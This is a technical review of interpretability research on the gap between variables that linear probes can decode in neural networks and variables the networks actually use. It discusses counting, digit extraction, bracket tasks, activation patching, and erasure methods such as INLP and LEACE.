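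In Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, ridge probes on activations averaged over the mentions predicted the number of mentions, N, with an R² of 0.977 to 0.997, depending on the layer. Averaging makes the task easier because the researcher supplies the locations of the mentions. If the model keeps a running count, its values at the N mentions are 1 to N, and their average, (N + 1)/2, determines N. Probes on the last token, which don't need those locations, had an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 on. The model itself was right only 13.7 per cent of the time when choosing among the digits 1 to 9, barely better than guessing.

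Garcia explains the gap geometrically. A token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the output matrix. The probe's weight vector is almost orthogonal to the rows for numbers, with a cosine of at most 0.032 in absolute value. This is hardly better than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of √(2/(4096π)), or about 0.012. For a probe that predicted the model's next token, the cosine was 0.115.

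Two of Garcia's other results weaken this explanation. First, a probe's weights need not point in the direction along which activations change with the count. When Garcia measured that direction using differences between averages or principal components, the cosines were 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random value. Second, on more natural prompts the same model counted correctly 88.7 per cent of the time, although the cosine was still only 0.015. Near-orthogonality therefore can't be enough to cause miscounting. A network can hold the count in one set of directions while later layers write the answer into others.

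Garcia then retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights, and left the rest of the network frozen. These are the accuracies when the model had to choose among the nine digits:

| Task | Original rows (%) | Retrained rows (%) | Rounded regression probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animals in a passage | 13.7 | 60.7 | 98.7 |
| Counting a character | 49.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
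| Length of a list | 57.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Addition | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The figures range from 60.7 to 100 per cent, but the highest is for addition, where the model was already right 93.3 per cent of the time (first column). The lowest is for the passages, the task designed to separate count from length.

The repair replaces nine output rows with a softmax probe trained on the last layer, with nine classes and no constant term. Its success shows that information about the count can be decoded linearly from the last layer, and that the original rows decoded it poorly. It doesn't show that the original network used the count, because retrained rows would decode an unused signal equally well.

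In free generation, the repaired model scored zero, down from 7.2 per cent before the repair, because it began its answers with tokens other than digits. When Garcia blocked all non-digit tokens, it reached 59.2 per cent. Small trained adjustments to the attention layers (7.67 million parameters) raised accuracy in free generation to 83.1 per cent. That result is also weak evidence about the original network, since new attention weights can change how the network counts as well as how it reports the count.

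Dai and Fan tested more directly whether models use the count. In six models with public weights, they moved the last token's activation along the probe's count direction, and the answers stayed the same almost everywhere. When they instead shifted the count at every item, about halfway through the network, three models' answers moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. Those models seem to use something at the items' positions that the probe at the last token does not capture. Every item in these lists was the same, so it could again be the count or the length.

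### Running index and final count

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies how language models count in long texts. Shan, Hu and colleagues scattered 1 to 10 records, each giving a city and a score, through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many records there were. They distinguish the *running index*, the number of records so far, from the *final count*, the total. A model that reads left to right can compute the running index at each record, but the final count only after the last one. The passages are about the same length whatever the total, so the model can't infer the final count from length.

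A record's position in the passage gives a clue to its running index, because later records have higher indices. Ridge probes at the end of each record predicted the index with an R² of 0.910 for Qwen and 0.827 for Gemma. Each passage had ten possible places for records, and a prompt with N records used the first N. If those places are uniformly random, position alone predicts the index with an R² of about 0.77 over the whole set of prompts. Gemma's probe closes only about a quarter of the gap between 0.77 and 1, and Qwen's about three fifths. Shan and colleagues note the link with position. They also ran a stricter test, which assigned each activation to the index with the nearest average activation. This was right 46 per cent of the time for Qwen and 40 per cent for Gemma, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

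Both models count better when they first write out their reasoning, usually by listing the records one at a time. In one comparison on Qwen, the nearest-average test recovered the index of the item just written with 98 per cent accuracy. But Shan and colleagues had selected reasoning with numbered items, so the index was often visible in the text, and the length of the text also increased with each item. Because all the prompts in this comparison had ten records, a probe reading the number of items still to come would score the same. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models linearly encode a similar quantity, the number of output tokens remaining.

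A better test used lists without numbers. Shan and colleagues deleted filler text from the prompt so that the positions matched, copied the activations for item k over those for item k − 1, and let the model continue. Qwen continued with record k + 1 in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. When they copied each item's own activations instead, this happened in 0 and 2 trials, respectively. The models therefore use something in those activations other than absolute position to decide what comes next. It may not be a count, because the copied activations also contain the name of the city, and a model could use that name to find the next record in the passage.

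Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and eight heads. Each input was 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, and the task was to count the occurrences of three given characters, which totalled between 1 and 10. The network that answered directly was right 21 per cent of the time, while the one that first copied out each matching character, without numbering them, was right 95 per cent of the time.

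At the position of the answer, the nearest-average test recovered the final count with 24 per cent accuracy in the direct network and 99 per cent in the listing one. Length cannot explain the 24 per cent, because the direct network's inputs were all the same length. In the listing network, every match adds two tokens, so the length of the list determines the count. The training history suggests that length explains much of the 99 per cent. After 400 of the 10,000 training steps, the test already reached 100 per cent when the network was given a correct list, although the network on its own was right only 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy for the running index peaked even earlier, at 73.7 per cent after 200 steps, and fell to 31.4 per cent by the end of training.

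List length may be more than a confound in this network, since the network could find the total by counting the items in the list it has written. Its answers do depend on the list. Zeroing the activations at the listed items cut accuracy from 95 to 59 per cent, while zeroing those at the matching characters in the input had no effect. A candidate program for this network should therefore take its count from the list, and a probe could test whether the network converts the list's length into a number before it answers.

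### Separating the count from length

Dai and Fan separated the count from the total length in language models by mixing a target item with distractors. Linear probes could read both, along nearly orthogonal directions, but the count was much less exact than on uniform lists. The rounded prediction at the best layer matched the true count 69 to 96 per cent of the time on uniform lists, and 19 to 29 per cent of the time in five of the models on mixed ones. The high scores on uniform lists evidently depend a good deal on every item counting, which makes the count equal to the list's length.

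The small design below shows how to distinguish the two. Its strings consist of a's and b's, and the variable is the number of a's. A real experiment would use many arrangements for each cell, put a fixed question after the string, and probe at the last token. In a language model, each letter would be replaced by a single-token word.

| Length | One a | Two a's | Three a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bbab (test) | abba | aaba |
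| 6 | babbbb | bbabab (test) | ababba |
| 8 | bbbbbabb | babbbbab | abbbabba (test) |

Each row holds the length fixed while the count varies, so a probe that reads only length gives the same output across a row. A probe that reads the share of a's can still order the strings in a row perfectly by count.

Each column holds the count fixed while the length varies, so it can reveal whether the probe relies on the share of a's. R² is undefined within a column because the true count is constant, so the test is whether the predictions change with length. If the probe reads only the share and was fitted to the six training cells, its prediction for two a's falls from 2.4 at length 4 to 1.6 at length 8.

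The cells marked "test" stay out of training. They lie on the diagonal where count and length rise together, so in the six training cells longer strings tend to have fewer a's. A probe that relies on length learns the wrong slope and does worse than a constant guess on the test cells. These are the scores of a linear probe for the count, without noise, when the activations contain only the signal named:

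| Signal available to the probe | R² on training cells | R² on test cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of a's | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of a's | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Number of b's | 0.57 | −0.65 |
| Length | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Length and share, as two numbers | 0.92 | 0.84 |

If all the letters were a's, as in Venkatesh's lists, the number of a's and the length would both score 1.00.

The last row needs a larger grid. A network that holds the length and the share separately has not multiplied them to get the count, but a weighted sum of the two comes close over such a small range. The sum's predictions for the three test cells are all correct when rounded to whole numbers. When counts and lengths vary more widely, its errors become large enough to show that the multiplication is missing.

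## The difference between a decodable variable and a used one

Careful choice of inputs can show that a probe reads the count and not the length of the list. It cannot show that the network's answer depends on the count. For a variable v of a candidate program, there are three separate claims to establish:

- The activations *contain* v if some function of them, however complicated, gives its value.
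- The variable is *decodable* if a simple probe, usually a linear one, predicts it on new inputs.
- The network *uses* v if changing its representation changes the output in the way the program says.

None of these claims implies the next. For example, a list of numbers that includes a base B and an exponent D contains enough information to compute the power B^D. But the linear regression that Darade and Thorat fitted to such a list explained only a quarter of the variance in the power.

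A decodable variable may have no effect on the output. In the double histogram program, for example, no step after layer 2 uses the counts, but they tend to stay in the residual stream, where a probe can still read them. Barez and colleagues describe such information as left over from earlier processing. A variable can therefore be used at one layer but not at another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the directions a probe reads for bracket depth has almost no effect on the output.

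A network that uses v must encode it, because its later layers recover it. A linear probe may still fail to decode v, because the encoding is not linear or because the network spreads v over several positions and the probe reads only one.

For a variable to count as used, changing it must also change the output in the way the program says. In the sorting program, changing a token's target position from 2 to 0 in the activations should move that token to the front of the output. If the change produces a jumbled list instead, the output depends on those activations, but not in the way the program describes.

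### Patching activations and blocking attention

Testing whether a network uses a variable requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on another input, replaces some of its activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes.

For the histogram task, the inputs could be "hello" and "helpo". The token at position 2 is an l in both, but its count is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. If copying the vector at that position from "hello" into the run on "helpo" changes the output there from 1 to 2, the output depends on something that differs between the two vectors. That may not be the count, because attention could also have mixed in information about the p, which the patch would remove too.

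Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what patching finds depends on the pair of inputs. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is English, because both sentences are.

Heimersheim and Nanda also explain why the direction of a patch matters. Suppose components A and B both feed the answer. Copying A's activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether A is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying it the other way tests whether A is necessary. If the network needs both components, restoring A alone achieves nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A works, while corrupting it does no harm because B takes over. Heimersheim and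 Nanda cite a study of language models in which such backups made up for about 70 per cent of a disabled component's effect. The network may therefore still use a variable by another route when an intervention has no effect.

A patch can also create activations that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this with several common methods. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these may even produce the output the researcher expected.

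Patching can be limited to a *path*, so that the replaced activations reach only one later component. Blocking attention is a cruder way to test a path. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by setting the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes 0, and the softmax divides the attention among the remaining positions. For example, blocking the first position changes the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 to 0, 1/2, 1/2.

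Geva and colleagues tested prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a band of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention in this way shows where information crosses between positions, but not what the information is. It also misses anything that crossed in an earlier layer or through a third position.

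### Extracting a digit

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat used both tools on a network whose candidate program is a formula. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer is the digit at position D when N is written in base B:

```
answer = floor(N / B^D) mod B
```

For example, 300 in base 16 has the digits 1, 2 and 12, because 300 = 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12. For D = 1, the formula computes the power 16, the quotient 18.75, its whole part 18, and the remainder 2. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starting points. They averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

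Linear probes decoded every step of the formula. They worked best at the D token, the last number in the prompt, for the first three quantities, and at the output position for the answer.

| Quantity | Best layer | Probe R² | R² from raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| floor(N / B^D) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The steps appear in the order the formula suggests, and the probes do far better than the raw inputs. But probes on untrained networks also recovered much of the first three quantities, in some places almost as well as after training. For the quotients, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

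The probing data help explain these high scores. They contain at most ten bases, so there are fewer than 60 combinations of B and D, and the same combinations occur in the data used to fit the probe and to test it. With 384 weights, the probe can memorise a power for each combination if the activations distinguish them.

Another reason the quotient is easy to approximate is that it equals N when D is 0 and is usually much smaller otherwise. If N is uniform and positions 0 to 3 are equally common, a signal that equals N when D = 0 and 0 otherwise predicts the quotient in base 16 with an R² of 0.995, without any division.

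Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the D token in different sets of layers:

| Blocked layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83 |
| 0 | 99.83 |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08 |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85 |
| All | 32.06 |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06 |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04 |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75 |

Layer 1 transfers most of the information the output needs from the D token, and it takes that information from the output of layer 0 at that token. Probes decode the quotient most accurately after layer 2, but they also decode it fairly well earlier, so the timing does not rule out the formula.

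Patching gave a clearer answer. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one input but replaced everything that the output positions read from the D token, at every layer, with what they would have read in a run on a second input, the *donor*. Suppose the original input is N = 300, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 2, and the donor has N = 500 instead. If the output reads the whole-number quotient from the D token, it now receives 31 instead of 18, and the answer should change to 15. These were the results, as percentages of inputs:

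| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 99.84 |

The result in the last row was almost inevitable. The network processes its input from left to right, and D comes after N and B, so the output can get D only from the D token. Replacing everything read from that token gives the first output position exactly the inputs it would have in the donor's run. The other two rows are the informative ones. The D token's vector depends on N and B, and a probe can read the quotient from it, but the output gets no usable information about N or B from it.

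Patching only layer 1 also worked partially. When the donor differed in D, the answer matched the donor's on 67.63 per cent of inputs, ranging from 43 to 81 per cent across the three networks.

Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that preserves most of the accuracy, to see how N and B reach the output. The sets they found kept about a fifth of the candidate connections and reached 93.40 per cent accuracy. In all three networks, N, B and D travelled to the output positions by mostly separate routes, and the researchers found no stable connection that combined all three before those positions.

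These experiments rule out a version of the program in which the D token's position computes the quotient and passes it on. The output positions could still compute the whole formula themselves once they receive N, B and D. Darade and Thorat did not analyze that final computation and do not rule this out. The test would also miss a backup in which the output reads the quotient from the D token only when the direct routes for N and B fail, because the patch left those routes intact.

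The D token's position holds a quotient that no later computation uses. Darade and Thorat suggest that this is a side effect of the architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so operations needed at the output positions also run elsewhere, where they can produce related quantities.

### Counting objects in images

The opposite mismatch occurs in a network that counts objects in images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches and produces the answer. The network perfectly counted the black rectangles in images that contained 1 to 10 of them.

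Huang and Chang ran a model on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy with B erased, so that A looked the same in both. They then copied A's activations from the two-object run into the same position in the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. A's token had evidently picked up something about the rest of the image that affects the answer. In the same layers, however, a linear probe on object tokens predicted the count poorly.

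In the final layers, by contrast, probes on object tokens were more than 90 per cent accurate, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. For the CLS token, probe accuracy passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but patching changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the CLS token is still receiving information from the object tokens in the middle layers, which replaces whatever was patched in, and that by the final layers this transfer has finished, so the object tokens no longer affect the answer.

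The probe may have done poorly on the object tokens in the middle layers because it was trained on only 750 images, while each token's vector has 768 entries. But the same probe succeeded on the CLS token in those layers, so the count was at least harder to read from the object tokens.

Another possibility is that each object token holds only part of the information and the CLS token adds up the parts. The experiments with more objects fit this. In one, the source image had three objects and the target image had only one of them, a rectangle. Patching the rectangle's activations raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. With a source image of four objects, patching the rectangle and one of the missing squares raised the answer to 3 in two of the layers, and also patching a second square never raised it to 4.

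These partial results also limit the claim that the model uses the variable. Patching the tokens changes the answer but doesn't set it to the source's count, which it would do if each token held the total. A candidate program in which every object token computes the total would therefore fail this test.

### How the gap changes with depth and training

Large language models show a similar delay between layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise most accurately at layer 8. Changing the activations there had no effect on the model's behaviour, but the same change did from about layer 36 on. A researcher who intervenes only at the layer with the highest probe accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model never uses the variable.

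Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a delay during training between when probes can tell right answers from wrong ones and when the model's own answers improve. The study covers six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, linear probes already separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. For the largest model, the AUROC of its answer scores was 0.524 early in training and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

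To test whether the models used the variable, Xun added a vector along the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. The effects were statistically indistinguishable in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the probe's direction moved the output away from the right answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it moved the output towards the right answer, but the effect had gone by the next checkpoint. Chance alone would produce about two differences among the 48 combinations.

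At the final checkpoint, the probe's direction still had no detectable effect in any of the six models, although the word "lagged" suggests that use eventually catches up with readability. Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about when control emerges with scale and with training, were both undecided. A smaller replication on another family of models gave results in the same direction, with weaker effects.

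The study also tested only one kind of intervention, a push along the direction the probe reads, at one place in the model. The work on counting showed that a probe's weights need not point in the direction along which the activations change with the variable, so the network could use the variable and still not respond to this push. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was also larger than the biggest effect in the study.

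*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports a different pattern for moral concepts in a language model. Probe accuracy reached its ceiling by the middle of training, while the average effect of intervening on the model's hidden states grew from 0.01 to 7.95. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory and uncontrolled. Still, both studies find that probe accuracy stops being informative early, while a network's reliance on the decoded variable can keep changing or never appear.

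### Prediction from unused traces

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose judging an interpretation by whether it predicts what a network will do on new kinds of input, rather than treating intervention as the final test. They show that internal patterns can predict this behavior even when the network does not rely on them.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every accepted string in the training data was properly nested, and every rejected one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The two rules give different answers for strings such as `())(`, which has equal totals but is not properly nested because its depth goes negative at the third bracket. On a test set of such strings, some networks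 followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule, although all were at least 99 per cent accurate on strings like those in the training data.

Li and colleagues then looked at the attention from the end of each ordinary string. In some heads, the attention weights separated positions with negative depth from the others. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 per cent mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so it was not essential for following the rule.

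To test what the heads do, the researchers forced all attention to be spread evenly over earlier positions. As expected, this made networks follow the nesting rule less closely when their heads always attend more to positions of negative depth. More commonly, heads switch between attending to positions of negative and non-negative depth, depending on the depth at the last token. Networks with these heads followed the rule more closely under even attention, so their original attention pattern was evidently interfering with the rule even though it predicts it.

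This result is less paradoxical given the depth program from the start of the report. That program needs only even attention, including in the second round that checks for negative depths, so forcing attention to be even would leave it intact. The networks may run something like it, with the uneven heads adding noise on unfamiliar strings, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

They found a clearer case of a trace that networks don't use in 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that follows sentence structure moves "does" to the front, while one that follows word order moves "doesn't". Networks with an early attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to follow sentence structure. The reported figures imply that about 76 per cent of them did, against about 40 per cent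 of those without such a head. Disabling these heads changed the networks' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average.

The heads do predict a network's rule, but making those predictions requires many networks. Li and colleagues could learn what a head signifies because they had many networks trained on the same task and knew how each behaved on new strings. For brackets, a network's depth and training settings alone predicted its rule better than the heads did, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.85. The heads predicted better when the researchers withheld all networks with a particular setting, with an AUROC of 0.73 against a near-chance 0.54 for the settings. Someone with a single network and a decodable depth variable cannot use this method to establish what the trace means.

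Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. They used interchange interventions to find the activations that hold the variables of a candidate program, then trained separate probes for correctness on these and on the remaining, unused activations. When they changed the questions, for example by adding typos or translating them, the probes on the used variables did better in seven of ten tests.

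The choice of activations mattered most when the questions changed. In one task, the model judged whether a price lay between two bounds. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar questions, but only 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. Another method inserted the variables the model used into other runs and checked the resulting answers. Its AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

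Li and colleagues predict which rule a network has learned. A variable that can be decoded but that the network doesn't use may be enough for that, if it tends to develop alongside the rule. A candidate program is a stronger claim, that the network reaches its output through certain intermediate values, and an unused variable can't support it.

Forcing even attention in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A variable that seems unused when a researcher intervenes on familiar inputs may therefore matter on unfamiliar ones, so the researcher should test both before ruling it out.

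## Testing use by removing a variable

Removing the variable and checking whether the network can still do its task is a more common test than activation patching. For example, a network that uses target positions to sort should sort badly without them.

A researcher who has trained a linear probe usually removes the direction of its weights. Let ŵ be the weight vector divided by its own length. At every position, the intervention replaces the activation vector h with

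```
h' = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ
```

This subtracts the component of h along ŵ and leaves the rest unchanged. Because ŵ · h' = 0, the probe now gives the same answer on every input. The remaining layers run on h', and the researcher measures how far the network's accuracy falls. Researchers usually take a large drop to mean that the network uses the variable, and a drop near zero to mean that it doesn't.

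Both interpretations assume that the variable is no longer in the activations, but the formula guarantees only that one particular probe cannot read it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang gives a counterexample in which y is 0 or 1 and the layer holds it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate is perfect, and removing its direction gives h' = (0, y). That probe now fails, but a new one trained on h' can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. The variable is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

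The check is to train a new probe on the altered activations. Jiang did this for five kinds of network: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which, like recurrent networks, update a running state from token to token. Each network had four layers and vectors with 128 entries. Jiang trained each kind from four random starting points on each of three tasks. In the parity task, the output at each position is whether the number of 1's so far is odd. In permutation composition, each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the output is which of the six possible orders they are in. The third task is to track bracket depth, capped at 10.

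New probes trained after the removal were almost always about as accurate as the old ones. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy was 100 per cent before and after the removal. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it was 98.7 per cent before and 98.8 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's, and only one of the other two differed substantially. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all K − 1 directions that a probe for K classes uses.

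Removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, but by at most 4.9 per cent on parity and permutations. Parity is the answer to the parity task, so the networks must depend on it, even though the usual interpretation of these results would be that they depend on depth but not on parity.

A single direction can also mislead because of how the probe's inputs were scaled. Jiang trained the probes on activations after dividing each entry by its standard deviation. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides them by the same numbers, so entries that barely vary can dominate the direction. In Mamba-130M, a language model fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02 per cent.

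The effect of removing a variable also depends on the layer chosen. On bracket depth, the probe for the same language model was most accurate after the last layer, where removing its direction caused a drop of 0.7 per cent. Four layers earlier, the drop was 46 per cent. In the four-layer Mamba, probes were perfect at several consecutive layers, so the choice of best layer depended on how ties were broken, and the drop was either 12 to 14 per cent or zero.

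### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep removing directions until no linear probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced this procedure, *iterative nullspace projection* or INLP, in *Null It Out* (2020):

```
repeat:
    train a linear probe on h
    remove the probe's directions from h
until no new probe beats chance
```

Each new probe has to predict the variable from information the earlier probes did not use. The removed directions together span a subspace, which the researcher then removes from the network's activations as it runs.

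Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so the comparison is with a random subspace of the same size. Jiang measured the damage as a relative drop:

```
drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance)
```

A drop of 0 means that removing the variable did not hurt the network's performance, and a drop of 1 means that the network does no better than chance. The drops are averages for the four-layer transformer, at the first layer where a probe could read the variable. Runs could use up to 100 directions, and most used all 100.

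| Task and layer | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | Full budget, probe | Full budget, random | New probe's accuracy after full removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, first | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 31 |
| Parity, last | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 66 |
| Permutations, last | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 19 |

On parity, the transformer could lose almost a hundred random directions out of 128 and still solve the task, but it failed without the directions the probes had found. The near-zero drop from removing a single direction was therefore misleading. For bracket depth, the comparison at the full budget is uninformative because removing random directions also causes a large drop, of 0.59. The comparison at 32 directions is much clearer. If the network was perfect before, a drop of 0.83 leaves its accuracy at about 25 per cent.

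The other architectures gave similar but noisier results. On bracket depth, the two Mamba models lost 0.56 and 0.67 when 32 directions were removed, compared with at most 0.03 for random directions. The results for the recurrent networks are less convincing, because removing random directions also lost the LSTM 0.28 and the GRU 0.14.

The parity result is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. Jiang intervened after the transformer's last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. The output matrix is linear, so it could hardly have produced the answer after a complete linear erasure. Bracket depth is the better test because three layers follow the removal and could in principle have recomputed the depth from the tokens.

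Many of the erasures were also incomplete. After the full removal, a new probe still got 66 per cent on parity, where chance is 50, and 31 per cent on bracket depth. The remaining depth signal was smaller than the gap between 31 per cent and the nominal chance level of 9.1, because the 11 depths are not equally common and control probes with shuffled labels scored about 24 per cent.

Results also varied widely between starting points. On parity, the transformer's drop at 32 directions was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and Mamba's drop at the full budget was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one of those Mamba networks, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, yet the network still solved the task.

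The final normalisation might explain this network, because dividing a vector by its length can make a variable linearly readable again. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for even parity and either (1, 2) or (1, −2), equally often, for odd parity. The average is (1, 0) for both, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the classes. But after division by the length, the first coordinate is 1 for even parity and about 0.45 for odd parity. Jiang doesn't establish whether this happened.

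In general, INLP can leave nonlinear traces of the variable it removes. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent.

In larger networks, INLP often fails to remove even the linear traces. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose vectors have 768 entries, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. Performance on parity still fell by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were removed. On bracket depth, Pythia's drop of 0.92 is harder to interpret because removing random directions also lowered its performance by 0.42.

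### Amnesic probing

Jiang's experiment is a version of *amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced to find out whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They removed a property with INLP from BERT's final vectors, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Their first experiment left the word visible in the input, so the original accuracy was about 94 per cent:

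| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt performance.

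Elazar and colleagues also tested whether removing a property destroyed other information. They gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained the output stage. Word prediction recovered fully for both sets of part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had evidently removed other useful information along with the relations.

They also removed properties from earlier layers. After they removed part of speech in the first seven layers, a probe on later layers was only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had largely recovered the property, either from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words. Removing a variable at one layer therefore doesn't keep it out of later layers.

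### Removing fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated amnesic probing with INLP and two more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. INLP needed 765 projections to remove the 45 part-of-speech tags from vectors with 768 entries. Word prediction accuracy was 14.6 per cent after INLP and 4.9 per cent after the same number of random projections, the reverse of the original result. For two of the three properties they tested, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the test could not show that the model used those properties.

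LEACE removed the same tags by erasing only 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 71.0 per cent, while erasing 45 random directions left it at 94.0. Although this drop is smaller, it is much clearer evidence that the model uses part of speech.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why so few directions are enough. It proves that a linear probe can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. The averages for K values differ along at most K − 1 directions, so removing the information that a linear probe can use takes at most one direction for parity, five for permutations, and ten for bracket depth.

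A single direction can thus be enough for parity, provided that the intervention subtracts along the right one. For a variable with two values, the LEACE formula reduces to

```
h' = h − d · [w · (h − m)] / (w · d)
```

Here d is the difference between the average activations for the two values, m is the overall average, and w holds the weights of a least-squares probe. The probe still measures how much of the variable is present, but the subtraction is along d, the direction in which the activations change with the variable. In Jiang's example, d is (1, 1). If the probe reads only the first coordinate and the two values of y are equally common, the formula maps both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (½, ½), which removes both copies of y.

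*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) confirms that LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary variable, but some linear scores may still rank examples better than chance even when the two classes have equal averages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection based on the difference between averages made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to read from word vectors as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the vectors less.

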